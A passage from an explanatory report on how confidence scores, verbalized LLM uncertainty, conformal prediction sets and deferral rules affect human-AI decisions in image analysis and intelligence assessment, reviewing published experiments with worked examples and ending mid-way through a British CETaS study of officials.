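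In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 crowd workers to guess whether people in a US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight of each person's attributes, such as age and occupation, and how common high incomes were among people with each attribute. They made a guess, received information from a model and then chose between their own answer and the model's. A correct final answer earned 5 cents and a wrong one cost 2 cents.

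Half the participants saw the model's score, worded as the number of times out of ten that it was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that the scores closely matched how often the model was right. Half also saw the model's answer, while the others had to decide whether to hand the decision to the model without seeing its answer. Each participant judged 40 people, with the model's scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so low scores were more common than usual.

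The scores affected trust as intended. Participants who saw them chose the model's answer much more often when the score was above 0.8, and seemed to choose it less often when the score was below 0.6. Without scores, participants followed the model about equally often whatever its confidence. The pattern was the same whether or not participants could see the model's answer.

But the final answers were not significantly more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65 percent of the time, and the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. When the model's confidence score was high, most participants already agreed with it, so there were few mistakes to correct. When the score was low, they had reason to doubt the model, but their own guesses were less accurate than its predictions.

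Zhang and colleagues also tried giving half the participants an advantage over the model. They trained that group's model without marital status, the most important attribute, and told the participants so. This information gap made no significant difference to how often people followed the model. The advantage was small, since the model's accuracy on ordinary test cases was 83 percent without marital status and 84 percent with it.

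Only 36 people saw scores and 36 did not, so the experiment could easily have missed a small gain in accuracy. In a follow-up, nine more people saw a chart of how each attribute contributed to the prediction instead of a score. The charts did not lead them to trust the model more when it was more likely to be right.

### When a score can help

In an invented example, an analyst and a model each label 1,000 images as "launcher" or "truck", and each labels 800 correctly. The model gives half the images a confidence score of 0.96 and the other half 0.64, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. The analyst labels 80 percent of each half correctly and makes mistakes that are unrelated to the model's. The analyst accepts the model's label when the score is 0.96 and keeps their own when it is 0.64.

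| Model's score | Images | Model right | Analyst right | Right under the analyst's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 500 | 480 | 400 | 480 |
| 0.64 | 500 | 320 | 400 | 400 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **800** | **800** | **880** |

The scores raise accuracy from 80 to 88 percent. Without the scores, the analyst would know only that the two labels differ for 320 images. The model is right about 160 of these and the analyst about the other 160, so the analyst would have an even chance of choosing the correct label.

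Now suppose the analyst mislabels the same 200 images as the model. Because there are only two classes, the analyst and the model agree on every image. No rule for settling disagreements can help, and accuracy stays at 80 percent with or without scores. The analyst could still use the scores to decide which images to check against another source.

Combining an analyst's labels with a model's does not necessarily improve accuracy, even if the two make mistakes on different images. If the analyst were also right about 480 of the high-scoring images and 320 of the low-scoring ones, the same rule would give 480 + 320 = 800 correct labels, even if the analyst and the model never mislabeled the same image. The analyst has to be more accurate than the model where the model's score is low, or be able to tell which of his or her own labels are doubtful. The crowd workers in the income experiment were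 less accurate than the model at every level of its score.

The analyst must also know when to switch. Let p be the model's score and q the probability that the analyst is right. If their mistakes are unrelated and they disagree about one of two classes, then

odds that the model is right = p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)]

If the model's score, p, is 0.96 and the analyst's own accuracy, q, is 0.8, the odds are 0.192 to 0.032, or 6 to 1, in favour of the model. If p is 0.64, the odds are 4 to 9, so the analyst should keep their own label. The odds favour the model whenever p is greater than q, so the analyst needs accurate values for both.

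An error in either the model's displayed confidence or the analyst's estimate of his or her own accuracy can remove the whole gain. If the model is overconfident and displays 0.90 instead of 0.64, an analyst who is right 80 percent of the time will always accept its label, and accuracy falls back to 80 percent. The same happens if the analyst believes he or she is right 97 percent of the time, because then even a score of 0.96 seems too low to justify switching. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) used a guessing game that recorded people's confidence before and after they saw an AI's, and concluded that how well people's confidence fits with the AI's affects how useful the AI is.

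Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou argued in 2022 that uncalibrated models can improve how people and AI work together, because people misjudge themselves. For example, if the software showed the overconfident analyst 0.99 instead of 0.96, the analyst would switch answers on the high-scoring images and accuracy would rise to 88 percent. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes a related claim about people's own confidence.

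Distorting the score is a poor solution for intelligence work, where the score may pass to other people and software. A commander who reads 0.99 will expect one mistake in 100 labels instead of four. Giving analysts a record of their own accuracy would deal with the same problem without changing the score.

### A small gain from uncertainty information

A larger experiment, reported in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), did find that uncertainty information made people more accurate. The tasks were civilian. Each of the 445 participants, recruited online, made 40 judgements about people's incomes, their credit or whether students would pass a class. Some had no help, some saw a model's prediction, and others saw the prediction with a display of its uncertainty. After each answer they learned whether they had been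 right.

The researchers estimated the uncertainty by running the model on 100 slightly altered copies of each case. A prediction was less stable if the model's probabilities varied widely across the copies.

Participants who saw the model's predictions were much more accurate than those who had no help. Adding the uncertainty display raised accuracy further, by about a quarter as much, judging from the test statistics. The evidence for this second gain is weak, since its p-value was 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The display also brought participants' confidence in their answers closer to their accuracy. Participants who saw the display took no longer to answer, so the gain did not come from working more slowly.

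Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty display were more accurate than the model predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw predictions alone. Everyone else would have done at least as well by copying every prediction. Marusich and colleagues point out that the people and the model had the same information, which left people little to add.

In a second experiment with 600 people, the researchers compared ways of displaying the uncertainty. A range of probabilities worked no better than a single probability, and a plot of dots worked no better than a needle. This suggests that designing an elaborate display for analysts may not be worth the effort.

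The quality of the displayed uncertainty is harder to judge. Marusich and colleagues checked their estimates against the correct answers, and they warn that their method is not meant for real use, where nobody has those answers. The check was also lenient. They found that the estimates' squared error was low when the model's prediction was right and high when it was wrong. With two classes, a right prediction gives the true class a probability above 0.5, so its squared error is below 0.25 even if the model is poorly calibrated.

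### Identifying aircraft with advice from a machine

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task closer to military work. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, which they could ignore, from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst.

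The experiment also varied how much confidence the adviser deserved, without using scores. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" for these conditions, while others read that it was still being tested and trained. This information is closer to analytical confidence than to a score, because it describes the basis of the advice.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The better description raised the rate for AI advice by only about 1.7 percentage points, mainly among people who already had a fairly high opinion of AI. Those who trusted AI less paid little attention to the testing, so a good test record may not persuade skeptical users.

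Knowledge of AI had a larger effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it into one index. The estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They think a short introduction to AI could make users more prone to automation bias than no introduction.

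Changing an answer can be reasonable, however. The advice was right about half the time, so many changes were improvements. Many participants also had little reason to trust their own judgement, since the average score in the practice rounds was 53 percent and guessing would give 50 percent. Sensibly, those who got every practice round right changed their answers less often after AI advice (18 percent) than those who got none right (over 25 percent).

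The descriptions of the adviser were also misleading. The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was correct, regardless of the description. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a claim about testing, but participants gained nothing by giving more weight to the adviser described as tested.

### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers at roughly 60 percent of the public's rate. (The paper gives two sets of figures, 14 against 23 percent and 6.5 against 11.6 percent, but the ratio is similar in both.)

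Cadets also responded more than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, compared with 11.7 and 11.4 percent for the public. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, the public followed wrong advice from an AI in 9 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain this.

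Skill, rather than training, may explain part of the difference. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public sample, so they had better reason to keep their own answers. To separate the two effects, a study would have to compare cadets with civilians who were equally good at the task. The public sample also took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were widely used. Still, the cadets' attention to testing is encouraging, because outside an experiment a well-tested model is usually more reliable.

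### Confidence that a language model puts into words

A language model usually answers in sentences instead of displaying a number as a classifier does, so people judge how reliable the answer is from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information about uncertainty is lost in this step.

They first had to obtain the model's own confidence, and there are several ways to do this:

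- For a multiple-choice question, engineers can read the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D as its next word, and scale them to add up to 1. This works like softmax in a classifier.
- For a short answer, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".
- A user can ask the model to state a percentage.
- A user can ask it to express its certainty in words, such as "I am not sure".

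The first two require access to the model's probabilities, which a chat window does not show. Steyvers and colleagues used these probabilities because earlier work had found them more accurate than the percentages a model states. Asking the model to reason step by step before it states a percentage can improve calibration, and for short answers some prompts have produced well-calibrated percentages.

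The researchers then asked the model to explain its answer, and showed the question and the explanation to people recruited online. Each person did this for 40 questions, estimating how likely the model's answer was to be right. The two main experiments had 301 participants, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

The table shows each model's expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better, and its AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

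| Model and measure | Model's probabilities | People reading ordinary explanations | People reading matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

People who read the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated the two fairly well. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

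Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the overconfident wording. Developers train language models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also generates its explanation after its answer, so the explanation may simply support whatever answer the model gave.

The gap narrowed when the wording of an explanation matched the model's probability. In the second experiment, participants read explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's probability. The researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase fitted the probability. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as right for probabilities up to 0.65, and "sure" for those above 0.75. They chose the limits that gave the best results, so the last column of the table overstates the benefit. When they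 averaged over all possible limits, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations.

An agency would need stricter wording. On Britain's Probability Yardstick, a probability of 0.8 is "highly likely", which leaves much more room for error than "I am sure". Software could choose the Yardstick term from the model's probability, provided someone had tested the model's calibration on similar questions.

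Matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also answered the questions themselves after seeing the model's response. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51 percent of the time and the model was right 52 percent of the time. Across both models used in these experiments, people chose the model's answer in 82 percent of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. Matched wording helped people recognise doubtful answers, but they did not know the correct ones.

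### Newer models and models that read images

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are old, and the gap may differ for current models. A newer result is a reason to be cautious about stated percentages. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had GPT-4.1 estimate the probability that learners would get each step of a problem right. Its estimates were too high by 0.33 on average, and by 0.47 when it was given more context. The estimates were almost unrelated to which steps the learners got right, yet when the researchers repeated the requests, the new estimates correlated with the old ones at about 0.77.

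These were estimates of other people's success, and a model may do better or worse at judging its own answers. But the result shows that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. If an analyst asks a language model the same question three times and gets "90 percent" each time, the repetition adds little reason to trust the figure.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, might identify a vehicle in a satellite image as "a missile launcher, 90 percent certain". It generates the "90" in the same way as the other words, rather than by comparing launcher, truck and tank, as a classifier does. Engineers could get closer to such a comparison by offering the classes as options A, B and C and reading the probability the model assigns to each letter. They would still have to test the calibration of both the stated figure and the letter probabilities, as they would with a classifier's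 scores.

The length effect may be a greater danger here than a wrong percentage. A vision-language model can follow its label with a fluent paragraph about wheels, shadows and a nearby road. If analysts react as the online participants did, they will find the label more convincing even when the paragraph gives no evidence of whether the label is right.

### From online volunteers to working analysts

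Sandia National Laboratories has studied computer vision aids for nuclear safeguards analysis, which is closer to intelligence work. The aids help people review photographs and overhead images to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020) found that people usually did better with a poor deep-learning aid than with none. In a set of slides, Sandia also reports that imperfect models can support decisions. It warns that users of very accurate models sometimes miss subtle but important errors, and that a user's expertise affects how they respond to a model's mistakes.

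The first warning agrees with earlier research on automation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who review accurate output get little practice at finding errors. The US Army hopes to reach a pace of 72 seconds per decision with Maven. At that pace, someone checking a model that is right 98 percent of the time would review 50 detections an hour, and about one would be wrong.

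The results from volunteers may not apply directly to analysts. Experts may gain more from confidence scores because they often have information that the model lacks. An analyst may know, for example, that a missile unit left the area last week or that the local army builds decoys. The volunteers who judged incomes or answered quiz questions had no comparable information, which is probably why their accuracy improved so little.

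Other differences make an analyst's position harder. The volunteers who judged incomes learned after every answer whether they and the model had been right, and could adjust their trust accordingly. An analyst may never find out whether a vehicle was a launcher. In the experiments by Marusich and colleagues, each of the two answers was correct half the time, whereas the objects that analysts look for are often rare. Unlike the volunteers, the officers who used Lavender reportedly had superiors demanding more targets.

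The arithmetic of the invented example applies to experts too. An expert who makes mistakes on the same cases as the model will gain nothing from its scores, and this may be common with images, since a decoy or a water tank can mislead both. Before adding scores to analysts' screens, an agency can have its analysts label a few hundred test images without help and have engineers compare their accuracy with the model's at each level of the score. If the analysts do better than the model on the low-scoring images, showing them scores will probably improve the final labels. If they fail on the same images as the model, a second sensor would be a better use of the agency's money.

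## Prediction sets and models that decline to answer

A score is of little use to analysts who don't know how far to trust it, or who misjudge the same images as the model. Software can instead show a prediction set, a list of labels built to contain the right one at a stated rate, such as 90 percent. It can also leave an image unlabelled and pass it to a person. In experiments, prediction sets helped people more than lists of a fixed length did, but a single label with a score sometimes worked better on easy images. Prediction sets can contain the right label less often than stated when new images differ from those the engineers used to set the rate.

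### Building a set from 99 images

Engineers usually build prediction sets with a method called split conformal prediction. They need a trained classifier and a calibration set, which is a group of labelled images that developers kept out of training. Suppose they have 99 such images and accept an error rate of 10 percent:

1. They run the network on each calibration image and subtract the score of its true label from 1. A tank with a score of 0.94 for "tank" gets 0.06, and a launcher with a score of 0.05 for "launcher" gets 0.95. This number is the image's mismatch.
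2. They sort the 99 mismatches from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For each new image, the software keeps every label with a mismatch of 0.8 or less, which means a score of 0.2 or more.

If the network scores a new vehicle 0.55 for "tank", 0.30 for "truck" and 0.15 for "launcher", the prediction set is tank and truck. In general, with n calibration images and an error rate of α, the engineers take the mismatch with this rank, rounded up to a whole number:

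rank = (n + 1)(1 − α)

Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

The new image's true label also has a mismatch, still unknown. The method works because, if the new image is just like the other 99, this mismatch is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true label. Statisticians call the share of sets that include the true label "coverage", and the method guarantees coverage of at least 90 percent on average.

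The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every possible order of arrival is equally probable. The network's scores do not have to be calibrated, and even a poor network will reach 90 percent, but with longer sets. Asking for a higher rate also lengthens the sets, and *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) notes that a set guaranteed to include the correct label 100 percent of the time has to list every label.

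The 90 percent is an average over many possible calibration sets and over all new images, so an analyst can easily read too much into it. The true coverage of any one threshold will usually be between about 83 and 95 percent with 99 calibration images, and between about 88 and 92 percent with 1,000. If a fifth of the prediction sets list every class, those sets are always right, so the rest need to be right only 87.5 percent of the time to keep the average at 90 percent.

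### When the guarantee fails

A new sensor breaks the condition. In the earlier example of a ten-class missile recogniser, the top label scored 0.90 on near-vertical views, so no other label would reach a cut-off of 0.2. Every set would contain one label, making the model look certain, but coverage would be 25 percent, the same as the model's accuracy, instead of 90 percent.

Repeated images of the same object can break the condition even when the sensor stays the same. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* warns that treating several coughs from one person as independent can give misleading coverage. Similarly, 99 frames from a drone video of three tanks contain much less information than images of 99 different vehicles.

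Prediction sets can miss a rare class every time even if the coverage guarantee holds. Suppose 10 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers. If the sets include the right label for 900 of the other 990 vehicles and for none of the launchers, coverage is 90 percent.

Engineers usually fix this with class-wise calibration, calculating a separate threshold for each class from calibration images of that class. If the mismatch threshold for launchers is 0.97, the software includes "launcher" in the set whenever that label scores at least 0.03. The set for the vehicle in the first example would then contain all three labels, assuming the score cut-offs for the other classes stay at 0.2.

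This repair needs many examples of the rare class. With a 10 percent error rate, it needs at least nine launchers. With fewer, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of launcher images, so the software has to add "launcher" to every set. Even with nine, there is a one in twenty chance that the true coverage for launchers is below about 72 percent. If 1 percent of vehicles are launchers, an agency that labels images at random would have to label about 9,900 vehicles to get 99 launchers.

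Stricter guarantees require more test cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a method for limiting severe errors on three collections of medical images. The method could certify an overall error rate of 5 percent on two of them, but it could not certify 1 percent on any. The collections had too few severe cases to prove a 1 percent rate, even if the method had made no errors. To be 95 percent sure that a model misses fewer than 1 percent of launchers, an agency would have to test it on 299 launchers without a single miss.

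Where launchers are rare, a low cut-off can also add "launcher" to many more sets where it is wrong than where it is right. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) uses two simulated users to show when this matters. One always recognises the right label if it is in the set, so longer sets do no harm. The other picks a label from the set at random, so every extra label lowers accuracy. Real analysts are presumably somewhere in between.

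When engineers know how conditions have changed, they can weight the calibration images to match, using a method developed by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues. Suppose 90 of the 99 images show vehicles in desert and 9 show them in snow, while half the new images show snow. Each snow image gets a weight of 5.5 and each desert image 0.55, so that both groups count equally when the engineers choose the threshold. They can estimate these weights from unlabelled images of the new region.

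After weighting, the 99 images are only about as informative as 33 unweighted ones, because the nine snow images carry half the weight. The method assumes that the same image would have the same probability of being a tank in both regions. It also requires some calibration images like the new ones, so it would not work here if the calibration set contained no snow images.

### Sets compared with lists and scored labels

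Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether people benefit from a prediction set whose length varies with the model's uncertainty. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming objects photographed from awkward angles, identifying the emotion in online comments, and sorting names in sentences by type. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers gave the lists and the sets the same coverage and told participants that coverage, but did not show anyone the model's scores.

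People given prediction sets were more accurate than people given three-label lists in all three tasks. The differences were statistically significant and medium-sized (0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations). In the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1 percent with sets and 55.4 percent with lists. The sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels. When the researchers lengthened the sets in the emotions task without changing the stated coverage, accuracy fell to 56.9 percent.

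Participants benefited most when the set contained only one label. They chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated coverage justified, so they seem to have understood what it meant. But in two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people using its sets. In the emotions task, the model's top label was right 67 percent of the time, so participants would have done better to copy it. They could not tell which label that was because the sets had no scores.

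Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared prediction sets with scored labels in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They had 600 people label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of the participants had no help, and the others saw the model's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a prediction set with 95 percent coverage and no scores. Twelve of the 16 photographs had been heavily blurred or covered with artificial snow or frost. The researchers classed each photograph as easy or hard based on how well the model did on it.

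The table gives estimated accuracy for four groups of photographs.

| Photographs | Average labels in set | One scored label | Ten scored labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

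On easy photographs, the model's top label was right and a set only added wrong alternatives. On hard, altered photographs, the top label was nearly always wrong, but nine out of ten sets included the right answer. Across the whole experiment, accuracy was 66 percent with sets, 63 percent with a single scored label and 41 percent with no help. These averages depend on the mix of photographs, three-quarters of which were altered.

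The sets kept their coverage on altered photographs by becoming much longer, which is not guaranteed to happen. Zhang and colleagues report that coverage tended to be about 80 percent for other selections of altered photographs. Each row for hard photographs is also based on only ten images. A classifier with three or ten classes cannot list 30 labels, so the advantage on hard photographs may not carry over to military vehicles.

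Newer medical studies mostly measure the prediction sets rather than the people who use them. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that when a cancer classifier's top label was wrong, the set included the right one 79.7 percent of the time. In one case the set showed that a further laboratory test was needed before treatment. But a doctor has to choose from the set, and a set listing every diagnosis would score 100 percent on this measure. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the labels that several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added classes that the experts thought unlikely.

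A set also omits information that an analyst could use. With a cut-off of 0.2, a vehicle scored 0.55 for "tank" and 0.30 for "truck" gets the same set as one scored 0.21 for "tank" and 0.78 for "truck". *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for a person to use a prediction set is not well defined, whereas decision theory specifies how to use calibrated probabilities. An agency that has tested its scores and found them well calibrated in current conditions should probably show them beside the labels in the set.

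### Limiting people to the set

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, went further with a strict system that let people choose only labels in the set. A lenient version also let them click "Other" and pick any category. In the experiment, 2,751 people made about 194,000 judgements on photographs in 16 categories.

The strict version produced higher accuracy across the whole range of competitive error rates. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people with a free choice sometimes found the right label when the set lacked it, but more often gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one.

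For the strict version, accuracy is a simple product:

accuracy = coverage × share of correct choices when the set contains the right label

The classifier was right 84.8 percent of the time, and people without help were right 76.0 percent of the time. If 95 percent of the prediction sets contain the right label, people must choose it from 89.3 percent of those sets to equal the classifier. Higher coverage means that more sets contain the right label, but it also makes the sets longer, so people choose correctly from them less often. The best error rate therefore depends on the people using the system and may be far from a round number such as 10 percent.

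Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found good error rates quickly by assuming that someone who picks the right label from a long set would also pick it from a shorter one that still contains it. One answer then provides evidence about many possible error rates. The method needs the correct label for each image, which intelligence analysts may not learn for months, if ever.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a series of decisions in a wildfire game. Its 1,600 participants decided where to fight a spreading fire. An AI agent rated the possible moves, and the software blocked those rated too far below the best one. Players with this help did about 30 percent better than players without it and over 2 percent better than the AI alone. The method had no coverage guarantee, so the result supports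 narrowing people's choices more than conformal prediction.

This is stronger evidence of teamwork than most experiments with displayed scores have produced, but forcing analysts to choose from the set would be risky in intelligence work. Every photograph in the 2023 experiment belonged to one of the 16 categories. An analyst who recognised a MiG-29 in an image labelled by the airliner model would need to reject the whole set. A sensible compromise would restrict the analyst to the set by default but allow "none of these" with a written reason.

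*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) keeps more of the person's judgement by starting with a set that the person proposes. An algorithm then combines that set with the AI's predictions into one joint set. One advantage for analysts would be that they write down their own candidates before seeing the model's.

Longer sets for difficult classes may also help people less. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave people sets with separate thresholds for different groups of cases, so that each group had the same coverage. This made the accuracy gains from the sets more unequal across groups. Raising coverage for a difficult group required adding labels, and people found the longer sets harder to use. The researchers recommend sets of equal length instead. That advice is doubtful for launchers, because an agency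 may prefer a long set to one that leaves the launcher out.

### When a model should pass an image on

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people without help were right 52.2 percent of the time on the hardest altered photographs. That was about as often as people shown prediction sets, and more often than people shown a single label with a score. In such cases it may be best for the software to show no label, which is called abstention. Passing the case to a person is called deferral.

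The simplest rule for deciding when to decline uses a threshold. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives a version in which the model answers if the entropy of its scores is low enough and otherwise refers the case to a doctor. Another rule uses prediction sets. The software labels an image only if its set contains a single label, and passes on the rest. An agency could relax this rule when the difference between the labels does not matter, for example if the set contains two kinds of truck.

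Engineers choose the threshold with a risk-coverage curve. Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues (2026), in *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, recommend such an analysis for models that refer uncertain cases to people. "Coverage" has a different meaning here: it is the share of images that the model labels itself. "Risk" is the error rate on those images. To draw the curve, engineers sort test images from the most to the least certain and calculate the error rate as they include more of them. An invented test with 1,000 images might give these results:

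| Coverage | Images the model labels | Wrong labels | Risk | Images passed to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 800 |
| 40% | 400 | 8 | 2% | 600 |
| 60% | 600 | 24 | 4% | 400 |
| 80% | 800 | 64 | 8% | 200 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 140 | 14% | 0 |

If the scores contained no information about errors, risk would be about 14 percent in every row. The steeper the curve, the better the model separates its right labels from its wrong ones. A commander who can accept a 4 percent error rate would choose 60 percent coverage, leaving 400 images for the analysts.

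### Analysts who receive only the hard cases

The curve leaves out the errors that analysts make on those 400 images. Suppose they would label all 1,000 images with 90 percent accuracy, at two minutes per image. A planner might expect them to get 40 of the 400 wrong. With the model's 24 errors, the total would be 64, and the analysts would work 13 hours instead of 33.

But images that are hard for a model are often hard for people. In the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues, even people who had no help were slower and less accurate on examples for which the model produced longer sets. If the analysts get only 80 percent of the 400 images right and need three minutes for each, they make 80 errors in 20 hours. Deferral would then still save 13 hours of work, but the total would be 104 errors, slightly more than the 100 the analysts would have made by labelling everything themselves.

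No public study seems to have tested this with intelligence analysts. Besides the lower accuracy, analysts may tire from seeing mostly blurred and ambiguous images, and they would get less practice with ordinary ones. If images arrive faster than analysts can clear them, there is also pressure to lower the threshold, as there reportedly was with Lavender when targets ran short. An agency should therefore time its analysts on images the model would pass to them, not on a random selection, before it decides how many analysts it needs.

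A better rule would send analysts the images they are likely to classify more accurately than the model, even when the model's confidence is fairly high. Researchers call this learning to defer. In the invented test, the model would mislabel 116 of the 400 hard images and the analysts 80, so sending those images to the analysts would result in 36 fewer errors. If the analysts were only 70 percent accurate on them, they would make 120 errors, four more than the model. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to distribute cases among several experts without training another model, whereas earlier work on prediction sets had covered only one expert at a time.

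Abstention also fails when a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as the airliner model did with the MiG-29. The analysts would not see such errors, because their queue would contain only images that the model classified with low confidence.

To find them, the software can send analysts a random sample of the images it labels itself, mixed in with the hard ones and without the model's labels. Checking 60 of the 600 in the invented test would add perhaps two hours of work. If a new sensor raised the error rate on these images from 4 to 75 percent, about 45 of the 60 labels would be wrong instead of two or three. Engineers could also use the checked images in a new calibration set, if they allow for how the images were selected.

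## Reporting and certifying a model's reliability in Britain and the United States

An agency that checks a random sample of a model's labels knows the model's current error rate, but the minister or general who acts on an assessment will rarely see that figure. Somebody first has to decide whether the model is good enough to use, and an analyst then has to put the error rate into a few words. In Britain, a study for two intelligence bodies proposed reducing everything known about a model to one rating. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has begun to accredit image models, but it publishes figures on speed and numbers of users rather than accuracy.

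### What senior British officials asked for

The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the British government, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned the study from CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security centre. Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, most of them intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. The researchers also ran an exercise with 16 senior officials from across government.

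In 2004 Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that several key judgements before the 2003 war did not properly reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. The British government responded by creating the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). Hughes and colleagues asked whether the standards that followed would still work when some of the evidence comes from a model.

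The exercise concerned election security. The officials received assessments supposedly based on a machine-learning classifier and had to decide what to do. The researchers invented the classifier but made its outputs technically plausible.

The officials examined these outputs much more critically than they normally examine intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with the uncertainty of a model whose workings nobody could follow, and they wanted supporting evidence from open sources or secret reporting that a person could interpret. A minority also asked how developers had trained and evaluated the model and how well it had performed.

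They generally trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to work out why. They would have used the classifier's output to start an investigation or direct the collection of more intelligence, but would not have taken high-stakes action on it alone. This is reasonable, because a classifier is trained to assign labels and given no information about causes. But classifiers can also fail badly at identification, as the Air Force's missile recogniser did.

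The officials' technical knowledge varied widely. Those who knew most led the conversation, and others could not follow parts of it. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Another could not have made a policy decision without first discussing the model with an expert. The group thought it essential to have a technical specialist in the room.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Their study covers strategic decisions by ministers and senior civil servants, not the tactical decisions for which soldiers use Maven. It also leaves out deliberate attacks on models and any AI-based intelligence that allies share.

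The exercise had no comparison group that received the same reports from a human source, so it is unclear how much of the extra scrutiny was due to the model. The classifier was fictional and had no true error rate, so there is no way to judge whether the officials trusted it too little or too much. Their requests are good evidence of what such readers want, but not of whether having it would improve their decisions.

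Meeting the requests also takes time, and Hughes and colleagues warn that checking a model's outputs by hand could use up the time the model saves. They also argue that analysts who refuse to use AI may break another British standard, which requires them to cover the available information comprehensively.

### From test results to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose to simplify the technical information in stages on its way to the decision-maker:

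1. Analysts receive detailed measures of the model, such as its error rates and its precision and recall at different thresholds. They also learn where the training data came from and who built the model.
2. They reduce these measures to two, the model's accuracy and its "historic consistency".
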